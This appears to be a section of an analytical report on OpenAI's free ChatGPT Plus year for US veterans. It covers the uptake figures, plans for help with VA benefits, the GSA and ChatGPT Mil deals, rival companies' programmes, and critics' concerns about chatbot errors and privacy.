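People leaving the military in 2026 entered a jobs market that Sisk described in July as "in flux", and nobody knew how AI would affect it in the long run. His article links to one report that veterans' jobless rates were below the national average in March, but also to another that unemployment among post-9/11 veterans rose in June as the national market slid. Monthly figures for such a small group vary a good deal, so one bad month doesn't establish a trend. But it does mean that a better résumé might not have helped a veteran who struggled to find work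 that summer.

Coaches and others who work with veterans treat AI as both a tool and part of the problem. Hudson and the Army's Thomas Easterly encourage people to use it. Trinidad Aguirre, a Navy veteran who runs a law group that represents veterans before VA, told Printz that entering the workforce was "more difficult than ever". He blamed AI, employers' growing emphasis on degrees and certificates, and the shift from a warfighter's mindset. "More difficult than ever" is probably an exaggeration, since recent veterans also faced a very bad job market at the end of 2011, but he may well be right about certificates. ChatGPT can help someone study for a certificate, but rewording a résumé can't replace one.

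Some evidence supports older kinds of job-search help. According to Printz, a 2023 evaluation for the Department of Labor found that soldiers who completed the Transition Assistance Program got jobs faster and were more likely to be working a year after separation. People who complete a course may be better organised to begin with, so the programme may not explain all of the difference. Still, the evaluation tracked whether people found work, which OpenAI has not reported doing for the veterans who claimed its free year.

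SkillBridge placements may also become more valuable if written applications stop being a useful way to judge candidates. The placements can take up the last 180 days of service, and about 12,000 people took part in the first half of fiscal year 2024. An employer who has watched the supply sergeant run a stockroom for three months doesn't need to judge her by her cover letter. But her commander must approve the placement, and a busy unit may not want to lose her early. ChatGPT could help her find a placement and write the request well in advance.

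## November and December 2026: 20,000 free subscriptions and a wider campaign

On Veterans Day, 11 November 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 20,000 servicemembers and veterans had claimed its free one-year subscription in the offer's first year. This is the main public measure of the campaign, because OpenAI has not reported whether those people found work. The number is large for a project that began with a few employees mentoring other veterans, but it is a small share of those eligible, and some of the 20,000 may hardly have used the subscription.

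### Plans for wider use

OpenAI's immediate plans were mostly for more workshops. Newsroom America reported that earlier workshops with NPower and the AI Collective in Hampton Roads were shaping what OpenAI would offer next. The company said it wanted to help veterans and their families use their military skills in their next jobs.

On 30 November, Graham reported that OpenAI wants veterans to use ChatGPT for help with their benefits and civilian life in general, as well as with work. The free year will do little to achieve this, because only about 400,000 people qualify at any one time, half of whom have recently left the military and half of whom are still serving. VA's disability programme alone pays more than 6.9 million veterans and family members. To reach older veterans, OpenAI would have to widen the offer or persuade them to use the free version, as it may have hoped to do with its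 sessions at the American Legion's convention.

Promoting ChatGPT for help with benefits would also extend the campaign to the area where the chatbot's mistakes do the most harm. Of the three veterans in the November announcement, two talked about looking for work and one about publishing books, and none described a VA claim. OpenAI should properly test ChatGPT on VA's rules and publish the results before it encourages veterans to rely on it for help with benefits.

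VA would be the obvious partner. At the launch, a spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to working with VA and the Pentagon, but a year later there was no sign of an agreement with VA to help veterans through ChatGPT. Without one, ChatGPT has to work from what the veteran types or uploads, which may not include a recent letter from VA.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, introduced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, which may change what "help with benefits" means. An agent that reminded a veteran to file a claim in her eleventh month out of the military could help her more than a well-written statement. Letting the agent file the claim by itself would be much riskier, since she might not read what it sent in her name.

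### Claiming a subscription and using it

OpenAI headed its announcement "20,000 veterans are using ChatGPT to build what comes next," but wrote in the text only that more than 20,000 people had claimed the free year. Claiming it requires an identity check and a few taps. Some of these people will have used ChatGPT every day of a long job search, while others will have tried it only twice. OpenAI also called all of them veterans in the heading, although some were still serving.

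The total cannot fall, even if every claimant stops using ChatGPT. Anyone who signed up on the first day, 10 November 2025, reached automatic renewal at about the time OpenAI published its announcement. Some early claimants may since have become paying customers, while others may have returned to the free version or stopped using ChatGPT, but OpenAI could still count them all among its 20,000.

### What share of leavers claimed it

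About 600,000 people could have claimed a free subscription at some point in the offer's first year, and a little over 3% of them, 20,000 people, did. Roughly 200,000 people leave the military each year, ten times the number who claimed. When the offer began, it was open to everyone who had left in the previous twelve months or was due to leave in the next twelve, about 400,000 people. Over the following year, another 200,000 or so came within twelve months of leaving.

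The 10% figure is more useful as a forecast. About 200,000 people become eligible each year, so if claims continue at 20,000 a year, about one in ten eligible people will eventually claim. Many of those who hadn't claimed by November 2026 still had plenty of time. A soldier due to leave in October 2027, for example, had only just qualified and has until October 2028 to claim. The pace could slow now that the launch publicity is over, or pick up if TAP counsellors start to mention the offer.

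Even a 10% take-up rate would be modest for a free offer. SkillBridge had about 12,000 participants in half a year, and a placement takes far more effort to arrange than a year of ChatGPT Plus.

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, so many leavers must already use the free version, despite the low uptake of the veterans' offer. Some will have seen no reason to verify their service for a better version. Others may never have heard of the offer, or may distrust a free subscription that later starts charging them.

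The value of the 3% also depends on who claimed. Pew found that officers were more than twice as likely as enlisted personnel to have a job lined up when they left the military. If most claimants are officers and retirees, OpenAI is mainly helping people who would probably have managed anyway. The 3% is more valuable than it looks if most are 22-year-olds leaving after one enlistment.

### What OpenAI has not published

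OpenAI could answer several of these questions with data it already has. ID.me can tell it whether a claimant is a servicemember, a veteran or a retiree, and when their service ends. The company could publish totals for each group without identifying anyone. It could also report how many claimants had opened ChatGPT in the past month, and how many were still using it six months after signing up.

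Renewal figures would be harder to interpret, since they would include both veterans who pay $20 a month because ChatGPT helps them in a new job and those who forgot to cancel. OpenAI should be able to tell them apart by checking whether anyone has used the account. It could then cancel the idle subscriptions and refund the money, which would cost it very little and suit a programme it describes as a way of saying thank you.

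To find out whether people who claimed a free subscription got jobs, OpenAI would have to ask them, and preferably some similar people who never claimed one. It also has not published an error rate for ChatGPT's answers about VA benefits, or results from the tests of ChatGPT's responses to distress that it mentioned in 2025. A bad result on benefits would be embarrassing, but veterans would learn which answers to check, and VA publishes its own error rates even though they are unflattering.

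### What the company stands to gain

At $20 a month, 20,000 free years of Plus are worth $4.8 million, but they probably cost OpenAI much less. An unused account costs it almost nothing, and many of the claimants would never have paid for Plus. OpenAI did give up some income from existing subscribers, since it applied the free year to their plans.

The possible income from renewals is also small. OpenAI would receive $480,000 if one claimant in ten kept paying for another year and $2.4 million if half did, and even the larger sum is trivial for a company with over a billion users. New customers are a real benefit, and OpenAI didn't mention them when it described the offer as a way to make the transition easier. But they would bring in too little money to be the whole explanation for the offer.

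OpenAI has also given free or discounted products to other groups, including educators and students, according to Axios. Under OpenAI's terms, the veterans' offer can't be combined with another promotion, so a veteran who goes back to college can't use a student discount at the same time.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a similar but larger offer to governments. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, OpenAI waived its licence fee of $15 per user per month and halved the price of usage. GSA expected the deal to run for 27 months from 1 October. As with the veterans' offer, getting started is free and the company earns money later if people keep using the product.

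That agreement could help more veterans with their benefits than the free year does. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. County and state veterans' offices should therefore be able to get ChatGPT cheaply for the staff who prepare claims. A trained representative who uses it to summarise a 600-page file is much better able to notice an error than a veteran working alone. The savings go to the office, though, so a veteran would benefit only if its staff had more time for each case or made fewer mistakes.

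### ChatGPT Mil

The Pentagon may be OpenAI's largest source of new users in the military. On 31 August 2026 it made ChatGPT Mil, a custom version of ChatGPT, available on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon says the service can support more than 3 million people. They can use it to chat, work with files, organise projects and build custom GPTs for unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

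OpenAI has a contract worth up to $200 million to supply the Pentagon with AI tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). At most, that is about forty times the list price of all the free subscriptions that veterans had claimed by November. The contract came before the veterans' offer, so the offer can't have helped OpenAI win it. The free year may still improve OpenAI's reputation with the officers and officials who will decide on the next contract.

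Servicemembers have also been under pressure to use AI at work. When GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". A pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" also appeared on work computers, and DefenseScoop found that a senior Army official and others in the same office wondered whether hackers were behind it. Still, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by the time ChatGPT arrived.

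A supply sergeant who leaves in 2027 may therefore have used ChatGPT at work for a year or more. She will presumably lose that account, and OpenAI's free year would let her keep using much the same product at home. But OpenAI's competitors will benefit from familiarity too. Google's Gemini had been on the platform since December, and a military version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, arrived on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. Anthropic's Claude was not on the platform after a dispute over its use for autonomous weapons and surveillance. A judge ruled in late August that the department had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

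The similarity between the two versions of ChatGPT also creates a privacy risk. ChatGPT Mil keeps its data within the Pentagon's environment, does not use it to train models, and is cleared for controlled unclassified information, sensitive material that the government has not classified. ChatGPT Plus is not cleared for it, and by default OpenAI can train on what Plus users enter. The Department of War promotes ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience", which makes it easier to learn but also easier to confuse with the commercial product. Someone who has spent a year pasting unit documents into ChatGPT Mil at work could easily paste an evaluation report into Plus at home. OpenAI could put a warning about this on the page where people claim the free year.

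On 2 November, nine days before the Veterans Day announcement, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise it on national security, particularly on working with American allies. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described the appointment as part of a trend of OpenAI moving resources into defence projects. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Fortune that the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Those concerns are reasonable, since Driscoll had been running a service whose members OpenAI supplies, but they are about government contracts and have little bearing on whether a veteran should accept a free subscription.

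### What other companies offer veterans

Axios reported at the launch that Anthropic, Perplexity and others had made similar free offers. Larger technology companies have mostly given veterans training instead. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus Access to US Veterans* describes three of these efforts. The Microsoft Software & Systems Academy trains veterans for careers in cybersecurity, cloud computing and IT management, and helps them earn certifications. Amazon's Career Choice for Military prepares veterans and military spouses for technology and logistics jobs at Amazon or elsewhere. Google offers free courses in digital skills, résumé workshops and resources for small businesses.

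These companies have commercial motives too. An administrator who trained on Microsoft's cloud services will probably recommend them to an employer, and Amazon needs people for its warehouses. But an applicant can show an employer a certificate, unlike a year of ChatGPT Plus. Amazon's programme also accepts spouses, whom OpenAI's free year excludes. OpenAI's offer has the advantage of requiring almost no commitment, so a veteran who qualifies for both could take Microsoft's course and use ChatGPT to study for it.

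### Supporters and critics

The best argument for the offer is that veterans can get help at any hour without waiting for an appointment, which Paul Nakasone emphasised in his Fox News article. This is valuable for someone on a night shift or at a remote base, and for the many people who start TAP too late to get much out of it. According to FedScoop, he also told reporters that veterans need access to AI because it now drives so much of the economy. That argument was probably stronger in November 2025 than it is now that more than half of the Pentagon's workforce has used GenAI.mil.

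J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has raised the most relevant objection, although he was discussing ChatGPT at the Pentagon. HODL FM, a news site, quoted him as saying that research shows people tend to give large language models "the benefit of the doubt". If he is right, ChatGPT's availability at all hours makes a wrong answer more dangerous, because a veteran who gets a confident reply at midnight may not call VA in the morning. The objection is much weaker for résumés, because the user knows the facts better than ChatGPT does.

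Almost everyone who has publicly praised the free year works for OpenAI, sits on its board or appeared in its announcement. Critics have mostly discussed chatbots in general or the company's defence work. Veterans' organisations could offer a more independent view, but so far they have mainly taken part in the training. The American Legion had sessions at its convention, and OpenAI planned an event with Wounded Warrior Project. Their participation suggests they see some value in learning to use AI, but it doesn't suggest that they trust ChatGPT with a disability claim.

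Some veterans probably now bring a chatbot's draft to the accredited representatives at the Legion, the VFW or Disabled American Veterans. If those representatives recorded their corrections for a few months, they would learn which mistakes ChatGPT makes most often and could warn other veterans.
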